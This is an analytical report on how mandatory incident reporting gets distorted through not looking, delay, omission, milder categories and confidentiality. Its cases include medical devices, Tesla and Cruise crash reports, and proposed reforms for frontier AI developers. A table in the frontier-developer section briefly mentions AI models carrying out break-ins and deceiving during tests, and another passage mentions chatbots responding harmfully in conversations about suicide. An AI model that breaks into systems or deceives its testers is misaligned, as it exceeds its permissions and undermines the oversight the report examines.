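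The reply is persuasive for the school buses. The law makes drivers stop because a child can step out from behind a bus too late for anyone to brake, so pedestrian detection, the second safeguard, is weakest when a car has failed to stop for a bus. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a nine-year-old girl who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV on her way to school. No bus was involved, but the crash shows that detecting pedestrians does not always prevent a collision when something hides the child until the last moment.

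## How do reporting duties distort what is reported?

A company that sees a warning sign has reasons to keep it to itself, because a report can lead to an investigation, a recall, lawsuits and bad press, while silence has no consequences for the company unless somebody finds out. A reporting duty is meant to counter those reasons, but it also gives companies new reasons to look less hard for problems, wait longer to report them or describe them as less serious.

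### When silence is cheaper

Suppose a firm cares only about cost and has found a fault that it must report. It will report if

cost of reporting < chance of exposure × penalty

If reporting would cost a firm $5 million, and staying silent carries a 40% chance of being exposed and fined $1.5 million, silence costs an average of 0.4 × $1.5 million = $0.6 million, so the firm stays silent. Reporting would be cheaper only if the fine exceeded $5 million / 0.4 = $12.5 million.

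This calculation assumes that a firm caught staying silent pays only the fine. If it also faces the recall and lawsuits it was trying to avoid, silence saves the $5 million only 60% of the time, and a fine above $7.5 million is enough to make reporting cheaper. Losing a permit is also a penalty, and may cost the firm far more than any fine.

A firm first decides whether to look for faults. Many reporting duties begin only when the firm is notified of a fault or discovers one, so a firm that learns of no faults has nothing to report under them. Suppose a search costs $1 million and has a 50% chance of finding a reportable fault.

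| | Fine of $1.5 million | Fine of $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of silence after finding a fault | $0.6 million | $6 million |
| Cheaper choice after finding a fault | Silence, at $0.6 million | Reporting, at $5 million |
| Average cost of searching | 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = $1.3 million | 1 + 0.5 × 5 = $3.5 million |

The larger fine leads the firm to report what it finds, but nearly triples the cost of searching. A fine for failing to report can therefore discourage monitoring unless the law also requires the firm to search. The calculation leaves out the injuries and lawsuits avoided by finding a fault early, as well as employees who report because they think they should.

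### Not looking

Ford learned late of two fatal crashes, which shows how little a company may know when its cars don't send it crash data. Consumer Reports worried that crashes could go unreported "simply because of how a manufacturer chooses to access its vehicle data". The crash order gave Ford no reason to have its cars send more data, though nothing suggests that Ford designed its system to avoid reporting.

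Becton Dickinson (BD), which makes infusion pumps, found many unreported events once it reviewed its service records. According to MedTech Dive, the review followed an inspection in March 2020 and covered 2 million records dating back to 2018. BD's spokesperson said that the resulting reports came from this review and were not delayed customer complaints. The distinction is fair, but BD already had the records, and the FDA's reporting deadline can start without a complaint.

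Manufacturers also miss events because the people who see them don't report them. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (2026) pooled surveys of health workers and estimated that 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device, but only 17% had ever reported one. The gap is approximate because results varied widely between surveys and the two estimates come from slightly different sets of surveys. Most of these health workers had no personal duty to report.

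### Delay

The best measurements of late reporting come from medical devices. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examines 4,432,548 initial reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. It compares the date the manufacturer said it had learned of each event with the date the FDA received the report.

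| Time from notice to report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, announced in *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* that more than 1.2 million reports had missed the deadline. That total includes every report with a missing or invalid date. About 600,000 reports were demonstrably late, or 16% of those with usable dates. The true share could be higher, because the manufacturers supplied the dates themselves.

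Manufacturers filed 7.4% of death reports late, compared with 12.8% of injury reports and 14.0% of malfunction reports. If they were simply hiding their worst failures, death reports should be late most often. But the cost model also predicts prompt death reports, since a hospital or family is likely to expose a death anyway, so these figures don't show why manufacturers report late.

*Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025) reports that three of the 3,028 manufacturers accounted for 54.8% of the late reports. They were BD (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%). Without exposure figures, these shares do not prove that the three companies have unusually bad records. If BD's explanation is right, its share also reflects its belated search of service records, and it would have appeared much more punctual without that search.

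Late reports often arrived in batches. About 42,000 of them, or 7%, concerned one glucose monitor. Its manufacturer had been filing other reports on time, but sent all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. The recall investigation may have uncovered them, or the company may have held them back until doing so no longer benefited it. Either way, the FDA could not have used them to prompt an earlier recall.

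Everhart and colleagues accept that some manufacturers may have been verifying events and gathering details. This explains a delay but doesn't excuse it, because manufacturers can add to a report later. The Philips case is more troubling. MedTech Dive cites an investigation by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica that found the company had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA about the crumbling foam in its breathing machines. Philips recalled more than 15 million of the machines in 2021.

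### Tesla's late crash reports

On August 19, 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's reports under the federal crash order. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists more than 120 reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes. The version of the order then in force required Tesla to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. Tesla submitted many of the reports in a single batch and the others on a rolling basis. It told the agency that a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the fault.

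If engineers repaired a broken database search and old crashes appeared all at once, one would expect Tesla to report them in a batch. But NHTSA had questions that this explanation did not cover. In a first letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA wrote that it had received allegations that Tesla had not reported crashes customers had told it about. The agency also asked about faulty communication modules in the cars.

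In October NHTSA revised its questions to ask how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its vehicle data do not support, and why the company had not reported a crash that killed four people. It also asked whether Tesla had finished searching the older data that its systems had failed to process properly. Tesla had until November 21, 2025 to answer. NHTSA appears not to have published a conclusion or imposed a penalty by early December 2026.

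A separate investigation covers crashes involving Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance system, in glare, dust and other conditions that impair its cameras. It includes one of the crashes in the audit that were reported late. In March 2026 NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) noted that Tesla had described limits in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying such crashes consistently. The agency thought this could have led to under-reporting.

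One of the crashes killed a person on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and the next day began developing an update to the software that detects impaired cameras. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes that NHTSA had identified. The document does not give the date when Tesla learned of the fatal crash, so Tesla may not have known about it for much of the seven months.

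### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, reaching 7.7 miles per hour and dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told regulators. The programmer Dan Luu published detailed notes on the firm's report. An engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning, and more than 100 employees knew about it later that morning. Cruise's accounts developed as follows:

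| Account | Did it convey the dragging? |
|---|---|
| Press statement, October 3, 12:53 a.m. | No, though employees said they did not yet know |
| Video meeting with NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | Cruise played the full video over a bad connection and did not mention it |
| Meeting with the DMV and highway patrol, 11:30 a.m. | The same |
| Full video sent to NHTSA, 1:40 p.m. | Yes, in the pictures |
| First written report to NHTSA, 2:37 p.m. | No |
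| Meeting with city agencies, 3:30 p.m. | Yes, officials saw it in the video and asked about it |
| Second written report to NHTSA, October 11 | No |
| Third written report to NHTSA, November 2 | Yes |

Cruise planned to let the video "speak for itself" and answer whatever officials asked. The law firm concluded that Cruise had probably tried to play the whole video, but did not interview the regulators. The DMV said Cruise had shown it only part of the accident, and suspended the company's driverless permit on October 24.

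The cost model explains this case poorly. Firefighters had freed the woman from under the car, and city officials saw the dragging within a day, so exposure was almost certain. According to the law firm, Cruise's leaders were "fixated on correcting the inaccurate media narrative" that their car had caused the accident. They emphasised the other driver's part and neglected their own car's. The omission of the dragging from the second written report seems to have been a simple failure of communication, because nobody had told the paralegal who filed it to add the dragging.

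Prosecutors nevertheless treated the false record as a crime. Cruise admitted providing it with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The company paid $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it keeps to the terms. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* reported that prosecutors cited Cruise's prompt internal investigation and cooperation.

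NHTSA had already fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports another $112,500 payment to the California Public Utilities Commission. With the $500,000 fine for the false report, the three payments come to about $2.1 million, less than half the cost of reporting in the invented example. Losing the permit hurt Cruise much more, because it could no longer run driverless cars in California.

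### Kinder categories

A company can also report an event on time but put it in a milder category. Everhart and colleagues note that device reports often label patients' deaths as injuries or malfunctions. Some of these labels may reflect real doubt about whether the device contributed, but anyone who searches only for reports marked "death" will miss these deaths.

The FDA once created such a category itself through its alternative summary reporting program, which from 1997 to 2019 let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports. The summaries did not appear in MAUDE, the agency's public database of device reports. Kaiser Health News revealed in March 2019 that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. For surgical staplers, MAUDE had 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while the summaries contained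 nearly 10,000 malfunctions.

The program had a sensible purpose, since FDA staff learn little from reading thousands of nearly identical reports, and companies with an exemption were following the rules. But a surgeon who searched MAUDE would have seen less than 1% of the stapler reports for that year. The FDA ended the program in 2019 and published the old data. A newer program still allows quarterly summaries of some malfunctions, but the FDA puts them in the public database.

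Companies have more freedom in the safety statistics they publish voluntarily. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticised Tesla's claims about FSD in a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), relying largely on a Reuters investigation. Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on during the five seconds before impact, while the federal order uses 30 seconds. Tesla's own FSD figures can therefore omit some crashes that it must report to NHTSA. The senators also complained that Tesla compared its cars' airbag deployments with a national count of crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader category that makes ordinary drivers look worse.

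### Reports that the public cannot read

Confidentiality limits what the public can learn from a report, even if the regulator receives it in full. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla had filed nearly 4,000 reports under the crash order, about 85% of all reports on Level 2 systems. Tesla had blacked out the written account in 99.9% of its reports as confidential business information. The public therefore cannot read the written account of most reported Level 2 crashes in the United States.

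Lambert found that General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none of their written accounts, so it is hard to see why nearly every account of a Tesla crash would reveal a trade secret. A carmaker might reasonably want to keep details of its software from competitors, but NHTSA's chief counsel can reject confidentiality claims, and the senators asked in their letter why the agency has allowed Tesla's.

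The redactions make independent checks slow. Lambert, who writes for the electric-vehicle site Electrek, has been matching the unredacted fields, such as the city, car model and time, with news stories about fatal crashes. Most of those stories had described the crashes as ordinary accidents. Matching works best for deaths, which local newspapers tend to cover, so the public is likely to learn less about crashes that cause only injuries.

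### Surges after lawsuits and publicity

Bayer's Essure was a permanent birth control device made of small metal coils that doctors placed in the fallopian tubes. The FDA received nearly 12,000 reports about it in 2017, compared with about 15,000 over the previous 14 years. In *Safety reporting of Essure medical device*, Zou, Davis and colleagues (2023) found another 4,994 from January to October 2018, Essure's last year on the American market. That is a yearly rate of about 6,000, more than five times the average before 2017, even though demand for the device had fallen sharply.

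By then many women were suing Bayer. Information in a legal claim can start a manufacturer's 30-day reporting period, and the database records the resulting report as coming from the manufacturer. Bayer submitted 90% of the 2018 reports. Ten of them concerned deaths, and six of those came from lawyers. Only 40% of a random sample of 500 reports gave the date of the event, so readers couldn't tell whether most of the injuries were recent.

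The reported injuries may still have been real. In the same sample, 71% of the women had undergone surgery to remove the device. The surge shows that more women's injuries were being reported to the FDA, possibly years after they happened, but not whether Essure was becoming more dangerous. Regulators could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss reports because lawyers sent them.

A rule change can have the same effect without a lawsuit. Breast implant manufacturers had also been using summary reports, and the FDA tightened the requirements in 2017. Reports of suspected implant injuries then rose from about 200 a year to more than 4,500 in 2017, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. A statistical test based only on the public count would have flagged the implants, even though the main change was in how injuries were reported.

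### Why better data can make a company look worse

Telemetry, the data that a car sends to its maker, lets a company learn of crashes that nobody reports to it. NHTSA warns users of its Level 2 crash data that telemetry capabilities vary widely, and that some manufacturers may hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them. The invented example below compares a carmaker whose cars transmit crash data with one that relies mostly on its customers.

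| | Connected cars | Unconnected cars |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Crashes that meet the criteria | 500 | 1,000 |
| Share the company learns of | 90% | 20% |
| Reports | 450 | 200 |
| Reports per million miles | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The connected cars appear more than twice as dangerous, although they crash half as often. Adjusting for mileage, the usual correction, does not help because the number of reported crashes is itself wrong. If the second company installed the first company's telemetry, its reports would rise from 200 to 900 without any change in safety. It would then have to explain the increase to journalists and investors, which gives it a reason not to install the telemetry.

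This effect probably explains part of Tesla's 85% share, although Lambert thinks Tesla's customers also drive more miles with driver assistance than any other carmaker's customers. Neither the share nor the monthly record highs that Lambert describes can show whether the system is getting worse.

Telemetry also has gaps. Tesla acknowledges that poor mobile coverage or damage to a car's communication equipment can keep the company from recording some events. A violent crash is more likely to destroy that equipment, so automatic data may miss some of the worst crashes. The police and the press are more likely to notice severe crashes, but a crash that telemetry missed will reach the company's reports only if the company follows up on what they learn.

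### Faults, unclear rules and uncertain causes

Many gaps in the data have innocent explanations. Software that searches for crashes can break, as Tesla says its software did. Rules can be unclear, as when Cruise and a Jalopnik reporter disagreed about whether a driver's takeover at a red light counted. The cause of an injury may also be unknown for months. Uncertainty can lead to too many reports as well as too few. The manufacturer of the Dario glucose monitor, for example, reported two deaths that were probably unrelated to the device.

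If a company blames missing crash reports on an innocent error, such as a faulty database, one way to judge the explanation is to check whether harmless and damaging crashes are missing at similar rates. A database fault should affect both equally often, while a company protecting itself would leave out more of the damaging ones. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison because they would need a list of the events the company failed to report. NHTSA asked Tesla for part of such a list in its first letter, but dropped the request for every unreported customer claim when it revised the letter.

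Incentives can prolong a reporting failure even when it is accidental. If a company's payment system stopped recording sales, someone would notice within hours. A crash-reporting system can stay broken for months without harming the company, and the failure may even improve its public record.

### What is known about frontier developers

No frontier developer is publicly known to have withheld a report that the law required. This is weak evidence of compliance, because the duties are new and the reports under California's law are confidential. The table separates disclosures by companies, officials and outside reviewers from inferences based on incentives.

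| Distortion | Documented | Inferred from incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking | Anthropic had no classifier record of some contractors' chats for 11 months, but nothing links this to a reporting duty | A developer may leave some uses unmonitored, because California's deadline starts with discovery |
| Delay | Anthropic took about seven months to discover one break-in by its model | A developer may take a long time to decide that an event qualifies |
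| Omission | No known case in a compulsory report | A short description may leave out the most damaging detail |
| Favourable category | A California official said that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold | A developer may attribute a model's deception to the design of a test |
| Confidentiality | METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples withheld from the public | Anonymous state totals will hide which developers report most |
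| Surge after publicity | Anthropic searched its old records after OpenAI disclosed its break-in | Reported incidents may rise after any scandal |

The official's judgment about OpenAI is evidence that the law is narrow and does not show that the company misclassified anything. Anthropic also had a sound security reason for withholding details of its monitoring.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million. Under the cost model, a developer guided only by cost and facing a 40% chance of exposure would report only if reporting cost less than $400,000. The European maximum is 3% of turnover, or €600 million for a company with €20 billion in sales. At the same 40% chance, such a company would report at any cost up to €240 million. Both calculations assume that regulators would impose the maximum fine, which the fines in the Cruise case give little reason to expect.

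The developers' behaviour in the summer of 2026 does not fit the model well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed break-ins that California law apparently did not require them to report. They may have expected the victims to disclose the break-ins first, valued a reputation for candour, or thought that other developers needed the warning.

The telemetry effect may already apply to these companies. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and published the four incidents it found. A developer that never ran such a search could truthfully say it knew of no incidents.

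## What would make reports fuller and earlier?

Each reform has to address the reason reports are missing or late. Promising not to punish people who report a problem helps if fear is keeping them quiet, but not if a carmaker never hears about its cars' crashes or a developer never searches its logs. Some reforms that work well in one field also have little evidence behind them in another.

### Aviation's protected reports

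On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to this failure.

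The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the system, but NASA has run it since April 1976. The FAA had recognised that its power to punish would discourage people from trusting the system, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. For the same reason, the system's analysts are not allowed to also work for the FAA or an airline, according to NASA ASRS.

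Anyone in aviation can send NASA a report, with their name on a separate strip. Two analysts screen it within five working days, and one may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip as a dated receipt, removes identifying details from the account and destroys the original, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The FAA does not ask for the reports and may not use them to punish anyone. The exceptions are reports about accidents and crimes, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names attached.

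The receipt matters because the FAA may learn of the mistake some other way. It can then still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) lists them:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
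- The pilot reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who drifts off the assigned altitude therefore has a personal reason to report quickly, even if nobody else seems to have noticed.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts from over 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280. In 2023, an alert about confusing pavement markings led Los Angeles airport to promise a larger painted X, closer to the runway edge, so that crews would not mistake a closed area for an open one. NASA can't order such corrections itself.

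Air traffic controllers' reporting provides some evidence that protecting people who report leads to more reports. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, controllers filed about 1% of the system's reports before they got their own protected program, and about 10% in 2010 and 2011. The program also gave them another way to file, which may have helped as much as the protection.

None of these counts measures how often dangerous events occur. The FAA warns that people differ in whether they know about the system and what they think is worth reporting, and that the data should not generally be used to determine trends. According to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Database Online*, NASA does not verify the accounts. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, but the drop does not show whether each flight was safer. When reports to a separate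 program fell similarly in 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation suggested seasonal effects and better safety among the possible causes, but warned that fewer employees might be taking part. AIN (2025), an aviation news site, noted that reports to NASA had stayed high, which makes lower participation a more likely explanation.

### Would the same protection work for companies?

The scheme suits individuals better than companies. A waiver removes much of a pilot's reason to fear reporting. A carmaker that reports a serious fault also faces a recall, lawsuits and bad press, and a regulator can't promise to prevent the lawsuits or the bad press. Removing names would hide little when so few companies make frontier models. Anyone who followed the news in the summer of 2026 could have identified the developer in an anonymous account of the attack on Hugging Face. Few large companies would go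 five years without a violation. A regulator that destroyed the original reports also could not check whether a company had fixed the fault.

Aviation covers companies through separate programs. NLR's *Proliferation of voluntarily-submitted safety information*, from a Dutch aerospace research centre, describes other FAA programs, including one for voluntary disclosure, that offer incentives to airlines as well as their staff. A report to NASA doesn't replace any report that other rules require.

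Protected reporting would be more useful for the people who see problems first, such as nurses, test drivers and the contractors who rate AI models' answers. A test driver could report being pressured not to take over from the car, and the employer would not receive the driver's name. NASA already runs a similar system for railway workers. The main cost is the expert staff needed to read every report. NASA received about 408 reports per working day in 2023.

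### Searching hospital records

Nurses can report only the problems they notice, even if they are well protected. Active surveillance uses records that hospitals already keep for treatment and billing. These records can show that patients with one model of artificial hip need repeat surgery more often than similar patients with other models, even if no surgeon blames the hip. They also show how many patients received each model, the exposure figure MAUDE lacks.

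An editorial in *The BMJ*, published alongside the study of late device reports, argued that Congress should make this a priority. It said MAUDE could be a "useful adjunct" to active surveillance, but called the use of data from routine care "essential to improving the safety of medical devices for patients", as quoted by BMJ Group. Late reports support this argument, because a search of hospital records does not have to wait for the manufacturer to report.

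Congress told the FDA in 2012 to build an active system for devices, but progress has been slow. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, describes what followed. An FDA-funded coordinating centre, NESTcc, recruited 19 health systems and research organisations and had a working data network by July 2021. Each hospital analyses its own records and shares only the totals. But by April 2024 only one of 14 potential partners had agreed to supply data for monitoring the first two types of device, duodenoscopes (tubes for viewing the small intestine) and surgical robots for removing gallbladders. The FDA hoped to have that monitoring in place by December 2024. That month, NESTcc's *Active Surveillance Update* (2024) still described it as a plan, and the centre's page has no later update and no results.

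One obstacle is that hospitals seldom record the code that identifies a particular device. The FDA can require manufacturers to print the code on the label, but it cannot require hospitals to enter it in patients' records. In pilot projects, researchers without these codes took much longer to find the right patients and sometimes could not find enough of them. The other obstacle is money, although the sums are small. The FDA put the cost at $8 million a year, and each data partner at $600,000 to $1 million. The $8 million would therefore pay for 8 to 13 partners, with nothing left for analysis.

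Smaller efforts have produced more. The health system Kaiser Permanente has used its records and device registries to find products with unusually high rates of repeat surgery. *Revolutionizing Utility of Big Data Analytics in Personalized Cardiovascular Healthcare*, a review, describes promising results from DELTA, a network that searches for safety signals automatically. AI software will be harder to follow than implants. Certified record systems are required to have a device-code field only for implanted devices, so a patient's file may not show which version of a program analyzed a scan. The monitoring project that the FDA has assigned to ECRI will have to deal with this gap.

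### Comparing one list with another

A regulator can also look for missing reports by comparing a company's list with another source's. NHTSA already checks police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies should have reported. With two lists, a regulator can also estimate how many crashes are on neither. Suppose a company reports 300 crashes, the police record 200 involving its cars, and 150 are on both lists. The company reported 150 of the 200 crashes the police recorded, or 75%. If it reported the same share of all crashes, there were 300 / 0.75 = 400. The two lists together contain 350 different crashes, so about 50 are missing from both.

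The estimate assumes that being on one list does not make a crash more likely to be on the other. In practice, severe crashes tend to be on both, which makes the company's reporting look more complete than it is. Insurance claims would add minor crashes that the police never attended, and hospital records would add injuries that appeared later. But none of these sources reliably shows whether an automated system was on. A crash missing from the company's list is worth asking about, but it does not prove a violation.

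For medical devices, part of the second list already exists. Hospitals report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, so the agency can compare the hospital's account and its date with the manufacturer's. If hospitals also sent the FDA copies of their serious injury reports, which would take little extra work, the agency could see when a manufacturer had held back a report. It would still miss the many events that hospital staff never report to anyone.

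### Reporting first and verifying later

In 2026, some commenters asked NHTSA to require independent verification of crash reports. The agency refused, arguing that verification would delay reports and add to companies' work. It wants reports while the evidence is fresh, so even an unproven allegation is enough to start the deadline. It also objected that some proposals, such as tamper-proof digital ledgers, amounted to design standards for vehicles. The agency said it investigates further when appropriate and does not rely entirely on company reports.

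This is a good argument against verifying a report before a company files it, but not against checking it afterwards. The order already allows for corrections, and NHTSA expects companies to update about 9% of their five-day reports on driver assistance and 4% of those on automated driving. If the agency spent ten hours checking each report in a 5% sample of the roughly 9,600 it expects each year, the work would take about 4,800 hours, or roughly three full-time employees, without delaying any report.

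Such a sample could catch misleading accounts, like Cruise's omission of the dragging, but not crashes that companies never reported. The agency would have to start some checks from police reports or complaints to find those. Its audit of Tesla is this kind of check, but it began only after many late reports had arrived. Routine sampling might have revealed the late reporting sooner.

### Assessors and whistleblowers inside AI companies

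Frontier models often have no second list, because the only record of an event is in the developer's own logs. Two developers have recently let outsiders work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

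OpenAI followed in November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

An incident report describes an event that the company has found and decided to report. An assessor inside the company can also find out which traffic the monitors skip, whether anyone has searched the old logs, and which events the staff discussed and judged not reportable. METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring had already worsened after it saw examples withheld from the public. But unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator with legal powers, these assessors are there because the companies agreed to have them. Six people can inspect only a tiny part of a developer's traffic, and OpenAI's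 agreed scopes may leave out a problem that later proves important. Both arrangements are too new to have a track record.

Employees can also reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended protecting whistleblowers and outside evaluators so that the public could learn more than developers disclose. SB 53, which followed that September, protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent or punish disclosures by these employees to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such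 reports and send the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

This protection covers some dangers that the company itself does not have to report. For example, a security employee could warn the Attorney General about stolen weights before anyone had been hurt. But it does not cover contractors, such as those who rate models' answers. Engineers without responsibility for safety have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. Employees also cannot report dangers that nobody at the company knows about.

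### Should near misses be compulsory?

The incident-reporting rules for AI mostly apply only when harm has occurred, and researchers disagree about whether they should be broader. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes the dispute. Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, want developers to report every incident, however minor, as well as near misses. Supporters of broad reporting argue that it would reveal harms that look trivial one at a time but are severe in total. The objection is that it would give companies and authorities far more work, particularly if people have to read each report.

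Crash reporting for automated driving gives a rough idea of how much work near-miss reports would add. NHTSA expects about 9,100 first reports of crashes a year and estimates that each takes a company two hours, or about 18,000 hours in total. In the study of 100 cars with cameras described earlier, near crashes outnumbered crashes by 11 to 1. At that ratio, near misses would add about 100,000 reports and 200,000 hours of work a year. Automatic reporting would take much less time, but NHTSA would still have to process the data.

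Frontier developers would also have to agree on what counts as a near miss. If a model refuses 10,000 requests for malware, that could be 10,000 near misses or a safeguard working normally. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists this as an unsolved question, along with whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is voluntary, so aviation's success, often cited as a reason to collect near-miss reports, is weak support for making them compulsory. It shows that people will describe near misses when they are protected, but companies might not describe them well under compulsion. A reporting duty could therefore cover only the short list of serious events suggested earlier. Developers could report common events, such as blocked attacks, as monthly totals and use protected voluntary reports for doubtful cases.

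### Estimating exposure and harm separately

Even complete reports can't show that a product is getting worse without a measure of how much it is used. Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods and comparing how fast each has grown. They call the trend "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per use is falling, and "escalating" if harm per use is rising and exposure isn't falling. They leave the trend unclassified when the evidence is too weak to tell.

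The worked example is about conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. A conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot encourages the idea or fails to discourage it, regardless of what the person does afterwards.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
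| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The number of harmful conversations increased, but each conversation became less likely to be harmful, so the trend counts as "mitigating". After allowing for errors in the estimates, Mengesha and colleagues give this label a 59% probability and "escalating" 10%, with the rest unclassified.

The absolute numbers are weak. They are based on OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, which the paper applies to every chatbot in both years. The rates of harmful responses come from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, so the rates in ordinary conversations were probably lower. Annual totals also hide changes within 2025. The paper's inputs imply about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million users × 0.15% × 60%) and 29,000 in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). The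 weekly number had risen and then fallen back to roughly where it started, even though seven times as many people were using chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such reversals.

Developers could easily replace most of these assumptions with their own counts. If they had to report both figures every quarter, using a fixed method, the reports would reveal a gradual rise in bad advice like the one in the earlier example. The reports would be less useful for detecting deliberate misuse. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in cyberattacks, because attackers don't announce themselves and their failed attempts mostly go unrecorded.

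### Penalties that reward speed

A daily fine gives a company that has already missed a deadline a reason to report sooner, but a flat fine does not. At NHTSA's maximum of $27,874 a day, a report seven months late could cost about $5.9 million. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation does not explicitly grow with the delay.

But punishing late reports too heavily can stop firms from making them. In the earlier cost model, reporting a fault cost a firm $5 million, and hiding it cost an average of $6 million because of a 40% chance of a $15 million fine. If the firm discovers an old fault after the deadline and must pay a $2 million penalty for reporting it late, reporting costs $7 million and hiding the fault is cheaper. The firm would save money by reporting only if the late penalty were under $1 million. This suggests a large penalty for concealment and a small one for firms that report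 late but before they are caught, provided that they report soon after discovering the event, since otherwise they could wait to see whether anyone noticed.

Aviation's ten-day limit runs from when the pilot knew or "should have been aware" of the violation, so a careless pilot gets no extra time. If the deadlines for carmakers and AI developers worked the same way, a company could no longer gain time by failing to look for problems. Regulators and companies would argue about what a company should have noticed, but published monitoring standards could settle some of those disputes. These arguments rest on incentives, and there is little direct evidence of how companies would respond.

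### Privacy and the people who read the reports

Most of these reforms require more data about patients, drivers or users. Keeping records inside each hospital, as NESTcc does, reduces the privacy risk but makes it harder to follow a patient who has an operation at one hospital and goes to another with complications. Removing names does not always protect privacy. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. A search for missing reports should therefore use only the details needed to match two records, such as a vehicle's identification number and the time of a crash, and leave out the driver's medical history.

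Regulators also need enough staff to act on the reports they receive. The FDA oversees about 900 device recalls a year, and the audit office found that the agency has too few staff to do this properly, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The FDA often skips its reviews of manufacturers' progress reports and its in-person checks on recalls. Even if a manufacturer reports a fault promptly and in full, the FDA may therefore never confirm that the faulty devices are out of use.
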